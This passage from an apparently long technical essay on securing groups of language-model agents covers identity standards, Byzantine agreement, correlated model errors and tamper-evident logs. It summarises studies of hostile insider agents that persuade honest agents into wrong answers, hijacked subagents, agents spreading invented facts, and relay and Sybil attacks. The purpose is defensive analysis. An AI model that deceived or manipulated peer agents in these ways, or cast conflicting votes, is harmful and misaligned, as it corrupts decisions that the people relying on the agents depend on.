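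The objection is only partly right about TRUSTFORK, because the attestation defence verified the labels and harm still rose. But that result comes from one orchestrator, and the defence verified only the provider and model. TRUSTFORK does not show that a verified owner, permission or track record would have the same effect.

A stronger argument for identity is that agents need it to hold a liar accountable. Suppose A pays $12,000 because of a false delivery report. To demand the money back, refuse the sender's next message or warn the other buyers, A has to know which firm's agent sent the report. If agents were anonymous, D could lie, get caught and return the next day under a new name.

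*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* therefore requires that people can trace every action to the identity and model that produced it. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, shares this concern. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that he is joining a project to build a lasting identity layer so that people on the web can tell who is responsible for an agent.

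After the IETF's November meeting, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why people want to identify agents and what identification means for the people those agents act for. The reason matters because different purposes need different information. A needs the name of a firm to recover its money, but needs the haulage company's record to decide whether 60 tonnes arrived. Knowing which agent forwarded that record may only be a distraction.

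One system can meet both needs, because its software can record an agent's identity without showing it to the language model. TRUSTFORK's first defence already did this by showing the orchestrator only letters while the software kept a list of which subagent was which. A company could use such a list to bar a dishonest agent or trace a bad payment.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) supports the same division of labour, arguing that a language model's opinion about who is speaking must never grant permissions and that only an outside authenticator should establish identity. Otherwise, a model might write in its notes that a user is a verified developer, and a later step might treat the note as fact. The paper reports no observed case of this, but warns that carelessly designed software could allow it.

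*Provable Authority* (2026) combines identity with evidence differently. Its protocol looks up an agent's permissions in its organisation's records, then checks current evidence and the remaining spending limit each time someone relies on that authority. For the steel buyers, the protocol would check both that C may approve the payment and that the delivery record supports it.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

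TRUSTFORK leaves two explanations open. Either the orchestrators relied on poor information about identity, in which case real credentials would have helped, or any convincing identity makes them neglect the evidence.

A better experiment would keep the task, the models, the position of the risky subagent and the available evidence the same. It would change only how the system handles identity:

| Condition | What the orchestrator sees | What ordinary software does |
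|---|---|---|
| No identity | Letters A to D | Nothing |
| Unverified identity | Each subagent's claimed owner and track record | Nothing |
| Verified identity | The same details, marked as verified | Rejects false credentials |
| Hidden verification | Letters A to D | Rejects false credentials |

The researchers would run each condition against two kinds of attacker. One would be an impostor that falsely claims the name and record of a reputable agent. The other would be the reputable agent itself, hijacked to follow an attacker's instructions. In both cases, another subagent would supply contradicting evidence before any harmful action.

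If poor information was the problem, verified identity should stop the impostor and work at least as well as letters alone against the hijacked agent. If identity makes orchestrators neglect evidence, they should obey the hijacked agent more often when they see its verified record than when they see only a letter. Both effects could occur, in which case hidden verification should cause the least harm.

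The experiment would also need runs without an attacker, in which agents with better records do give better answers. Hiding those records might make an orchestrator safer against a hijacked agent but worse at its ordinary work. TRUSTFORK can't show how much worse, because all its tasks include a risky subagent.

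## Whether Byzantine guarantees hold for mixed groups of language-model agents

The steel buyers still have to agree on the invoice, whatever they know about each other's identities. Agreement protocols guarantee a result only if honest agents follow the protocol, everyone can tell whether two votes are the same, the number of bad agents stays below a known limit, and no single flaw can cause more agents to fail than that limit allows. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary servers but doubtful for language models.

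### Honest agents that do not follow the protocol

In the theory of Byzantine fault tolerance, an honest participant carries out a fixed algorithm, whereas a language model generates a plausible response to a prompt. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents can agree without being given an algorithm.

Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop while all the honest agents held the same number, and that number was one of their starting values. A run failed if it reached 50 rounds without a decision.

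Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any attacker succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most of the failed runs stalled. Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, and this warning alone lowered the success rate of the larger of the two models from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest agents. The attackers had to send everyone the same message and could not forge identities or block messages, so they were much weaker than agent D. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate, again mainly by preventing a decision.

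These results don't contradict the theorems, which prove that a suitable algorithm exists but not that a group of agents will find it. With no attackers, a simple program that adopted the lowest starting number would have succeeded every time. Anand and Pappas make the same distinction about their number game. Their Llama agents sometimes failed to agree even without an attacker, and giving them more rounds did not reliably help.

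Both experiments used small models. Berdoz and colleagues used two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the Llama model had 3 billion. Stronger models can do much better. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of GPT-4o agents playing a similar game without an attacker agreed in 95% of runs. That game was also easier, because it ended as soon as the honest agents chose the same number, with no vote on stopping.

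The most recent models still disagree on harder tasks. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave agents running on Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 models different facts about a company's workload and asked how many workers it needed. In one task they only had to combine the facts. In the other they also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its estimates for each job were within one worker of each other after ten rounds:

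| Task | What agents shared | Groups that agreed | Groups that agreed and were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | Numbers and explanations | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Combining facts | Numbers only | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Resolving duplicates and cancellations | Numbers and explanations | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Resolving duplicates and cancellations | Numbers only | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the harder task with explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups agreed on an accurate answer in all 40 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol groups did so in only five. The experiment does not exactly repeat the March one, because Gao told the agents that the median estimate would count and never asked them to agree.

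Gao reported results for one model at a time. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) mixed four model families in a game with the same structure as the invoice case. Four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, and the stag hunt succeeds only if all four join it. One player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, which made full cooperation impossible.

Among the other players, Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up on the stag for good after the betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and earned much less. GPT-4o gave up for good in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. This difference suggests that the models do not fall into stable types, as El Mir and colleagues claim they do.

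Replicated servers rely on honest machines producing identical results from identical requests, but even the same model may answer the same question differently. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers put each of 756 game scenarios to a model five times. GPT-5 made the same choice all five times in 61.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 92.7%.

### When two answers count as the same

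The votes "pay" and "hold" are easy to compare. But if one buyer's agent writes "pay once the missing 12 tonnes arrive" and another writes "hold until delivery is complete", someone has to decide whether these are the same vote.

Some systems use a language model to decide whether answers match. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for a "consensus judge", which decides whether all the answers are "effectively the same". If the steel buyers all rely on one judge, it can determine the outcome alone, which voting should prevent. If each buyer runs its own judge, A and B may count the same votes differently.

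Approximate matching can break the quorum guarantee even when everyone counts correctly. Suppose the buyers vote on how many tonnes arrived, treat figures within one tonne of each other as a match, and need three matching votes:

1. A reports 47 tonnes, B reports 48 and C reports 49.
2. D tells A that it counted 47 and tells C that it counted 49.
3. A has three votes that match its own figure: its own, B's and D's. It settles on 47.
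4. C also has three, from itself, B and D. It settles on 49.

The quorum proof depends on an honest agent supporting only one decision. B sent everyone the same number, but its vote counted towards two.

In the protocol that He and Yu (2026) analyse in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, one participant proposes an exact action and the others endorse it, reject it or abstain. Each signed vote includes a hash of the proposal, so ordinary software can check that the votes concern the same text. However, the group can only accept or reject what someone has proposed, so it may never vote on a better answer.

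### One bad agent that wins over the others

A network designed to tolerate one lying member has no guarantee of working correctly if two members lie. An attacker normally has to break into a second server to control it, but may be able to gain control of a second language-model agent just by sending it persuasive messages.

In a May 2026 experiment, Sun and colleagues placed one hostile agent among three honest GPT-4o agents. Agreement fell from 95% to 86% when the hostile agent followed a malicious prompt, and to 83% when the researchers had trained it to choose disruptive numbers. The three-point difference could be due to chance. The trained agent put its number into a fixed message, so it did not learn to argue.

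In November, members of the same research group trained an insider that did. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on records of past discussions to imitate the honest agents. The insider practised against this model. In a real debate, it drafted several messages and sent the one that the model predicted would work best.

In a number game, it cut agreement among three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B from 46% to 14%. In debates over multiple-choice questions, it argued for a chosen wrong answer, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. Ju and colleagues also tested several defences in the debates:

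| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Weighting answers by confidence (CP-WBFT) | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Receivers judging answers themselves (SAC) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Byzantine filter (W-MSR) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Training honest agents on examples of the attack | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The insider was also hard to find. A language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in 13% of debates, and it accused someone in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

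A group of three honest agents and one attacker meets the classical limit, but the classical model treats each honest agent's vote as a fixed input. Suppose honest agents A, B and C see from the delivery record that steel is missing, and would all vote to hold payment. The attacker, D, has only one vote and cannot change the result. But if the agents talk first, D may convince B and C that the missing steel came on a second lorry. B and C then sign "pay" and send it to everyone, as the protocol requires, and all the honest agents correctly record a three-to-one vote to pay.

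B and C have followed the protocol, so they are not faulty in the classical sense. If they were counted as faulty, the network would have three faulty agents, though it was designed to tolerate only one.

False information can spread in the same way. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (June 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues divided the facts of a news story among GPT-4.1 agents and gave one malicious agent invented facts instead. When all the agents could talk to each other, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the misinformation, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions.

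GPT-4.1 had recognised every piece of this misinformation when it could read the whole article. The honest agents probably failed because each had only part of the evidence, and they lost much of it as they talked. After three rounds, GPT-4.1 groups mentioned only 32.2% of the important facts in the news stories without an attacker, and 19.3% with one. Wan and colleagues compare the 19.3% with 46.5%, but their main results report 46.5% for a separate set of ethical dilemmas.

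Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised subagent can pass malicious instructions to its peers until the whole network is affected. The number of compromised agents can therefore grow during a discussion.

Training honest agents to resist persuasion worked best in the debates, and it also worked against an older attack that was not in the training examples. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider to evade the defence. The steel buyers would also have to trust each other to do the training, since firm A cannot inspect firm C's model.

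### A weakness that all seven agents share

Agents can fail together without communicating. The classical fault-tolerance theorems hold even if the faulty agents conspire, as long as there are no more than f of them, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is not quite right that classical fault tolerance assumes independent failures. Independence matters when a designer chooses f.

Suppose each of seven agents approves a bad invoice 5% of the time. Seven agents can tolerate two failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more is:

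1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.4%

If all the failures come from one shared weakness, the seven agents fail together, and the chance is 5%. Adding agents helps only in the independent case:

| Agents | Failures tolerated | Chance of more failures, if independent | Chance of more failures, if fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |
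| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 5% |

Even partial sharing undoes most of the benefit. If a common weakness accounts for one percentage point of each agent's 5%, the risk for seven agents is about 1.2%, three times what it would be if the agents failed independently.

He and Yu prove in general that if some hidden event makes enough agents endorse the same bad proposal, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the chance of that event, however many more copies join the vote. They call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that an agent obeys the protocol. Every signature is valid and no agent sends conflicting votes, but the group approves a proposal it should have rejected.

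They also work out how many votes a network should require. Let N be the number of agents and f the number of liars. Let e be the number of honest agents that might endorse the same bad proposal, and u the number that might fail to endorse a good one. The required number of votes, q, must meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a bad proposal cannot pass.
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting proposals cannot both pass.
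- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good proposal can pass.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven agents, one of which lies. In a mixed group, at most two honest agents endorse the same bad proposal and at most one fails to endorse a good one, so a threshold of five votes meets all the conditions. In a group of clones, up to five honest agents endorse the same bad proposal and up to two fail to endorse a good one. No threshold works for the clones, because blocking a bad proposal requires a threshold of seven votes and a good one is guaranteed only four.

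Measuring e is difficult. He and Yu point out that a few hundred test cases cannot support a claim that something goes wrong only once in a million decisions. An average over ordinary invoices is also a poor guide to what happens under attack. If D's owner finds a phrase that fools every agent, it can put that phrase into every invoice and raise the 5% to close to 100%.

### Whether different models fail separately

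A mixed group helps only if no single weakness affects every model. The older method of having separate teams write the same program relied on the same assumption. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 and, as He and Yu recount, found that such programs can fail together.

Language models from different companies also share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge simple claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. For two models with the same error rate p and a correlation r between their errors, that chance is:

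p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The formula shows how much that difference is worth:

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong, if errors are independent | Both wrong, different families | Both wrong, same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The second row applies only if the correlations stay the same as models improve. At an error rate of 5%, mixing model families would then remove about a quarter of the shared errors, but leave about six times as many as there would be if the models erred independently.

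The measured benefit was smaller still. In same-family pairs, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' internal activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Models from different families may make less correlated errors, but a mixed pair can still make more mistakes if one of its models is less accurate.

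Other tests point the same way, though each has a weakness:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But nobody knows in advance which model will be best.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.
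- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions. This sample is too small to show how often models from different companies share errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. That is far too little for a network that needs seven independent agents.

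Wan and colleagues found that a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents still mentioned 59.8% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. Most of the improvement probably came from replacing GPT models with ones that lost fewer facts. Gemini and Qwen also kept more facts than GPT models in single-model groups, and the single-model groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen averaged about 56%.

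These experiments mostly concern unintentional mistakes. A deliberate attack may be more specific to one model, which would make diversity more useful. Ju and colleagues tried their insider on six other models without retraining it. It failed against Gemma-3-12B but worked to some degree against the other five. They did not test mixed groups, where one resistant agent might have helped the rest.

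Mixing families is still worthwhile if the added models are about as accurate as the ones they replace, because it partly restores the assumption that agents fail independently. Agents from four different brands can still make the same mistakes, so the steel buyers should measure how often theirs do before they choose f.

### Running the agreement in ordinary code

The program around an agent's language model can send messages, check signatures and count votes, so that the model only decides whether the firm should pay. This restores the assumption that honest agents follow the protocol, because ordinary code carries out the same steps regardless of the model's input. Restricting the model's answer to "pay" or "hold" also restores the assumption that votes are comparable.

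The experiments so far have moved only part of the agreement process into code. Anand and Pappas's filter raised agreement from six runs in ten to every run when there was no attacker, although Llama still chose each new number. In Ju and colleagues' number game, a similar filter raised agreement under attack only from 14.0% to 23.3%. The honest agents still decided where to move next, and the insider could influence that decision. A complete classical protocol would make the decision in code instead of leaving it to the model.

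The program can also collect every agent's vote before any agent reads the others' arguments. D then cannot talk B and C into changing their votes, so the number of bad agents is less likely to grow. This method suits the steel buyers if all four can read the delivery record, but it works poorly when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. In Gao's task of combining facts, groups that shared explanations agreed on an accurate answer in 220 of 240 runs, compared with 8 of 240 for groups that shared only numbers.

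As a compromise, the agents could exchange source documents but not opinions. B could send A the haulage company's signed record without arguing for payment. This would reduce the opportunity for persuasion but not eliminate it, because D could still forward a document containing hidden instructions.

### Checking the answer outside the vote

He and Yu prove that no rule based only on signatures and votes can guarantee a correct decision, even when the code counts the votes perfectly. The same seven signed approvals could come from agents that are all right or all wrong, and the rule has to treat both cases alike. A guarantee needs something else, such as a trusted checking program, independent evidence or a justified limit on how many honest agents will make the same mistake.

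An external check can catch a mistake that all the agents share, although it does not make them fail independently. If a program compares the invoice with the haulage company's own record before releasing any money, a mismatch blocks the payment even with seven approvals.

Where no such record exists, contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the false one, and a program can detect this shared error without knowing which claim is false. Agents could be tested the same way, with claims such as "all the steel arrived" and "some of the steel is missing" in separate prompts.

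This method misses models that are consistently wrong. Suppose some steel is missing, but every agent says all of it arrived and denies that any is missing. Each agent's answers are consistent, so someone still has to weigh the steel to find the error.

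## What a verifiable identity standard would have to provide

Weighing the steel would show whether all 60 tonnes arrived. It would not show which agent lied about the delivery, or how many of the votes on the invoice came from the same firm. For that the buyers need reliable identities, and the attacks and theorems described so far imply eight requirements for a standard that provides them:

| Requirement | What it stops | What supplies it today | What is missing |
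|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the name refers to | Several agents passing for one | SPIFFE names, OAuth client IDs | Separate fields for software, running copy and principal |
| Fresh proof for one recipient | Replayed logins, stolen tokens | Mutual TLS, DPoP | A rule that makes such proof compulsory |
| Delegation that only narrows | False claims of authority | OAuth token exchange, mainly for one hop | A chain that every server can check |
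| Fast revocation | Long use of a stolen credential | Short-lived tokens | Quick notice to other firms |
| Logs that peers compare | Undetected equivocation | PeerReview's method, public certificate logs | A common log format for agents' messages |
| One vote per accountable party | Sybil attacks | Contracts, industry bodies | An authority that strangers accept |
| Minimal disclosure | Tracking of the agent's user | Selective disclosure | Broad support for proofs that services cannot link |
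| Replaceable algorithms | Forgery after an algorithm fails | Hybrid signatures | Hybrid signatures on live messages |

Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards and policy documents and found that none covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Authentication is the most mature part.

### What the name refers to

Otsuka and colleagues point out that "Agent C" can mean at least four things: the model, the model together with its instructions and tools, the copy running on a particular machine, or the authority that firm C has delegated to it. The steel buyers need different meanings for different tasks. To count one vote per firm, they need to know which firm each agent acts for. To shut out a single hijacked copy, they must distinguish it from the other copies. If someone rewrites C's instructions, C's name will change only if the name covers those instructions.

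A credential should identify the principal, the software and the running copy separately. Flanagan reports that two IETF groups again discussed the distinction between software and running copy in November.

Names also have to be unique. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, forms an agent's name from the first eight hexadecimal characters of a hash of its public key. That allows about 4.3 billion names, but in a network of 77,000 agents there would be an even chance that two had the same name. The ERC-8004 registry already had more agents than that on one blockchain.

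D could also generate key pairs until one produced C's name, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts, or a few days on an ordinary computer. A registry can refuse duplicates, but the draft's simplest level lets developers create names without any server. Using all 64 characters of the hash would solve both problems.

### Proof that works for one recipient only

In the basic challenge and response, C signs a random number that A has just sent. D can get around this by passing the number along:

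1. D tells A that it is agent C, and A sends it a challenge.
2. D contacts the real C on some pretext, such as a question about prices, and sends it the same challenge.
3. C signs the challenge and returns it to D.
4. D hands the signature to A, which finds C's valid signature on a fresh number.

To prevent this, C should sign the recipient's name and a fingerprint of the connection along with the number. The signature D obtained would then name D, and A would reject it. If D posed as A when it contacted C, the signature would name A, but A would still reject it because the fingerprint of D's connection to C would not match that of D's connection to A. Mutual TLS ties the proof to the connection in this way.

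Fane's August revision has a stricter procedure than the basic one. An identity provider issues the challenge, which expires after five minutes. The recipient then checks the signature, compares the key with the one on file for that agent, and confirms that the challenge is current, unused and from a trusted provider. Comparing the keys stops D from supplying its own.

The random values stop D from reusing an old signature. Fane says they also prevent a signature meant for one recipient from working at another, but the signed text contains the agent's name and not the recipient's, so the relay attack above would pass all five checks unless the connection itself protected against it.

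A must be able to show C's vote to B, but must not be able to show C's login proof to anyone. Each vote should therefore carry a signature that anyone can check, and the signed text should name the invoice and the ballot. Votes and login challenges must also have different formats. Otherwise, D could send C a vote to pay the invoice disguised as a login challenge, and C might sign it.

### Delegation that can only narrow

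When agent C passes work to a subagent, it should be able to pass on some of its rights but never add any. Suppose the chain looks like this:

| Grant | Rights | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director to agent C | Pay invoice 7731 and read its delivery record | $12,000 | 17:00 |
| Agent C to its subagent | Read the delivery record for invoice 7731 | None | 16:00 |

A server that receives the whole chain can check that C signed the second grant, that every right in the second grant is also in the first, and that the second expires no later than the first. If the subagent then writes a grant allowing another agent to pay, the server will reject it, because the subagent never had that right.

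Servers rarely do this. Besides the lack of a common token for such chains, Otsuka and colleagues cite the different words firms use to describe rights. A program can easily check that $10,000 is less than $12,000, but it can't as easily check whether one firm's "settle invoices" is narrower than another firm's "manage supplier accounts".

The OpenA2A draft offers a shared vocabulary of labels such as `payment:process`. These are easy to compare but too coarse for the steel buyers, since the same label fits a $12 payment and a $12 million one. A companion draft, *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), covers delegation between agents and narrower grants.

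Narrowing the grant at each hop does not limit total spending either. C could let five subagents spend $12,000 each. No grant would exceed C's own, but together they would allow $60,000. The payment server also has to add up all spending under the director's original approval.

### How much damage an hour allows

The OpenA2A draft includes bearer tokens that last one hour, and one of its sample policies allows an agent 100 calls a minute. At that rate, a thief who copies a new token can make 6,000 calls before it expires. A five-minute token would limit the thief to 500.

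The benefit is smaller when D hijacks C itself, because C can keep renewing its token until firm C notices. Suppose that takes ten minutes:

| Situation | Calls with one-hour tokens | Calls with five-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| D copies a new token and nobody notices | 6,000 | 500 |
| D hijacks C, and firm C stops issuing it tokens after ten minutes | Up to 7,000 | Up to 1,500 |
| The same, but the server checks a current revocation list on every call | 1,000 | 1,000 |

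The second row allows for a renewal just before the cut-off, which gives D ten minutes plus the full life of one more token. The third row depends on how quickly firm C notices, not on the token's lifetime.

Even 500 calls are too many if each one can move money, so a token for an irreversible action, such as the $12,000 payment, should work only once.

Shorter token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuing server. With a five-minute lifetime, each agent has to renew its token twelve times an hour, and a server outage of more than five minutes stops them all. Checking a revocation list on every call creates a similar dependence, and may show the list's operator which services each agent uses.

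Fane's draft also describes a credential that a recipient can check without contacting the registry that issued it. This is convenient during an outage, but an offline recipient cannot learn that the credential has been revoked. If the credential lasted 24 hours, like a sample trust credential in the draft, D could make 144,000 calls with it.

Adopting a new key under the draft does not immediately revoke the old one, which stays valid for seven days by default so that other systems have time to update. This overlap is sensible for routine maintenance, but after a theft it would give D another week with the stolen key, or about a million calls. To prevent this, Firm C would have to suspend the agent or set the overlap to zero.

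If D stole C's key on Tuesday, C's votes from Monday are still good, but D can now sign a new vote and date it Monday. The buyers need a record, outside D's control, of which votes existed before the theft.

### How logs expose conflicting messages

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed such a record for networks whose members do not trust each other. Every participant logs the messages it sends and receives. Each entry k has a sequence number s, a type t (such as "sent") and some content c. It also has a hash that depends on the previous entry:

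h(k) = H( h(k − 1), s(k), t(k), H(c(k)) )

H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. With each message, an agent also sends its signature on the latest sequence number and hash, which commits the agent to everything in the log up to that point.

Some of the other participants act as witnesses, who collect these signatures and check the log. In a network of four, A, B and C can all be witnesses for D. The invoice vote would go like this:

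1. D sends A a vote to pay. It records the vote as entry 41 and includes its signature on that number and hash.
2. D wants to send B a vote to hold. If it records this as entry 42, its log will contain both votes for anyone to read. It therefore starts a second version of the log, in which entry 41 is the vote to hold.
3. A and B each return a signed receipt to D and forward D's signature to the witnesses.
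4. C compares the signatures and finds two different hashes for entry 41. An honest agent never signs both.
5. C sends the pair to A and B, which can check it with D's public key.

D might try to hide the split by using different numbers in the two versions. C would ask for all the entries between the two signed hashes, and D could not supply them, because no single log contains both. If D refuses to answer, the others can only suspect D, since a slow connection looks the same, but they can stop dealing with it until it replies.

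In this simple case, A and B could have caught D by showing each other their signed votes. The log helps more when each message looks fine to its recipient but the sender can't honour both. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage and grants eight to one client and five to another. The steel supplier's agent could do the same by promising 40 tonnes to one buyer and 35 to another when it has 60 in stock.

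To find other kinds of misbehaviour, a witness reruns the participant's program on the logged inputs and compares the results. This works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. An agent's developer could log the model's answer as an input and let witnesses rerun only the ordinary code around it. The witnesses could then verify that the code sent the logged answer, but not that the model gave it. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

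Using witnesses adds little overhead for four firms but a lot for a large network. If up to 10% of 1,000 agents may be faulty, each agent needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. Under Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, nine are enough if the network accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some agent has only faulty witnesses. Both figures hold only if D can't register hundreds of agents and fill the witness positions with them.

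### Logs for the authorities

An authority can also issue a credential in C's name to D, dishonestly or by mistake. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of website certificates, which anyone can search for suspicious entries. The eventual aim is for browsers and other clients to refuse any certificate that is not logged. If agents' credentials were handled the same way, D would have to publish its false credential where firm C could find it.

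The OpenA2A draft adopts this method for agents' credentials. The registry hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It can then prove that a credential is in a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes.

The log's operator could also equivocate by showing one version to firm C and another to A, so users need to compare the final hashes they receive. The OpenA2A log covers only the issuing of credentials, not the messages agents send afterwards, so it would expose a false credential for C but not D's two votes.

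### Why catching D does not save the $12,000

Agent A paid as soon as it counted three votes, so the money was gone by the time agent C found the two hashes. PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected an honest participant. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detecting it afterwards is not enough when the harm can't be undone, as when a cash machine pays out money.

A could hold the payment until B and C confirm that they received the same vote from D. That would provide prevention rather than just detection, but A would then depend on replies that might be late or false. Agreement protocols solve this problem with 3f + 1 agents and extra rounds. Detection needs only one honest witness to expose D, even if most of the network is corrupt.

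The evidence is still useful after the loss. Firm A can show it to a court or an insurer if the buyers' contract makes a firm liable for its agent's conflicting votes. The buyers can also remove D. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* suggests combining fault detection with fault tolerance, so that a network ejects faulty members before there are too many to tolerate.

Seven agents can tolerate two liars at once. If they expose and remove each liar before the next one appears, they can tolerate four in total, because the network still has four members when the last one appears. Without D, only three steel buyers remain. That is too few to tolerate another liar, so they would need to recruit a replacement.

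### Who could limit extra identities

Removing D achieves little if D can rejoin as E. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore require each participant to have a key tied to a unique identity, but they leave it to others to provide those identities. Douceur's result implies that strangers in a large network realistically need an authority to do so.

Such a limit should apply to the accountable party, not to its agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which companies had 144 non-human identities for every human one, so a ban on running several agents would be unworkable.

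Several bodies could enforce this, and each would exclude somebody:

| Who enforces the limit | How | Who finds it hard to join |
|---|---|---|
| The members themselves | A contract lists one voting key per firm | Any newcomer |
| An industry body | It checks who owns each firm | Small firms and firms from other industries |
| A bank or government register | It checks legal identity | Hobbyists, and people without accepted documents |
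| An open registry | It takes a deposit that liars forfeit | Anyone short of cash |

Deposits remove the need to check ownership, but they have to be large. If four extra identities let D gain $48,000, each deposit must exceed $12,000 even if D is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one half, each deposit must exceed $24,000. An honest firm would have to tie up the same amount to cast one vote on its $12,000 share.

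An open network can reduce the burden of identity checks by verifying owners only for agents that vote. An unverified agent could still offer steel or inspect a delivery, as long as someone checks its work.

A reputation score is a poor substitute for verifiable identity. Fane's draft combines nine factors, of which age and history count for 5%. A new agent that scored zero on that factor and full marks on the rest would get 0.95, which is above the 0.90 needed for the highest trust level.

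Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its authority. A credential can name firm D as the responsible party, but without a contract, a court may not hold D liable.

### Authority without a name

The steel buyers are companies and expect to be named on an invoice. A person who uses an agent for private matters has more to lose from being identified. Flanagan's examples include people managing a medical condition, looking for affordable housing or seeking a new contract without their current clients finding out.

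An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flying, but instructions to an agent may also disclose a medical need, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. If the agent uses one identifier everywhere, different services can combine their data about the user.

Many services do not need the user's name. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority for an action without identifying who granted it. A landlord's booking system, for example, might need to confirm only that a real person has authorized the agent to arrange a viewing.

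Selective disclosure makes part of this possible. In Flanagan (2026), in *SPICE*, the example is a credential that contains someone's name, address, date of birth and professional qualification, shown to a service that needs only the qualification. The usual method works like this:

1. The issuer adds a long random number to each fact and hashes the two together.
2. It signs the list of hashes along with the holder's public key.
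3. The agent shows the signed list, the qualification and the random number that belongs to it.
4. The service hashes the qualification and the number, and finds the result on the list.
5. The agent signs a fresh challenge to prove that it holds the matching key.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, the service could hash every possible date of birth until one matched the list.

Flanagan warns that services can still link an agent's visits. The agent shows the same signed list and public key each time, so two services that compare records will recognise it. It could use a different credential for each service, but this would mean more work for the issuer. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid showing the list, and Otsuka and colleagues note that such proofs can make separate uses of a credential unlinkable. Neither method helps if the request itself identifies the person.

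### Signatures that firms can replace

All of these measures depend on signatures that D cannot forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them requires changing algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which aim to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move to those standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

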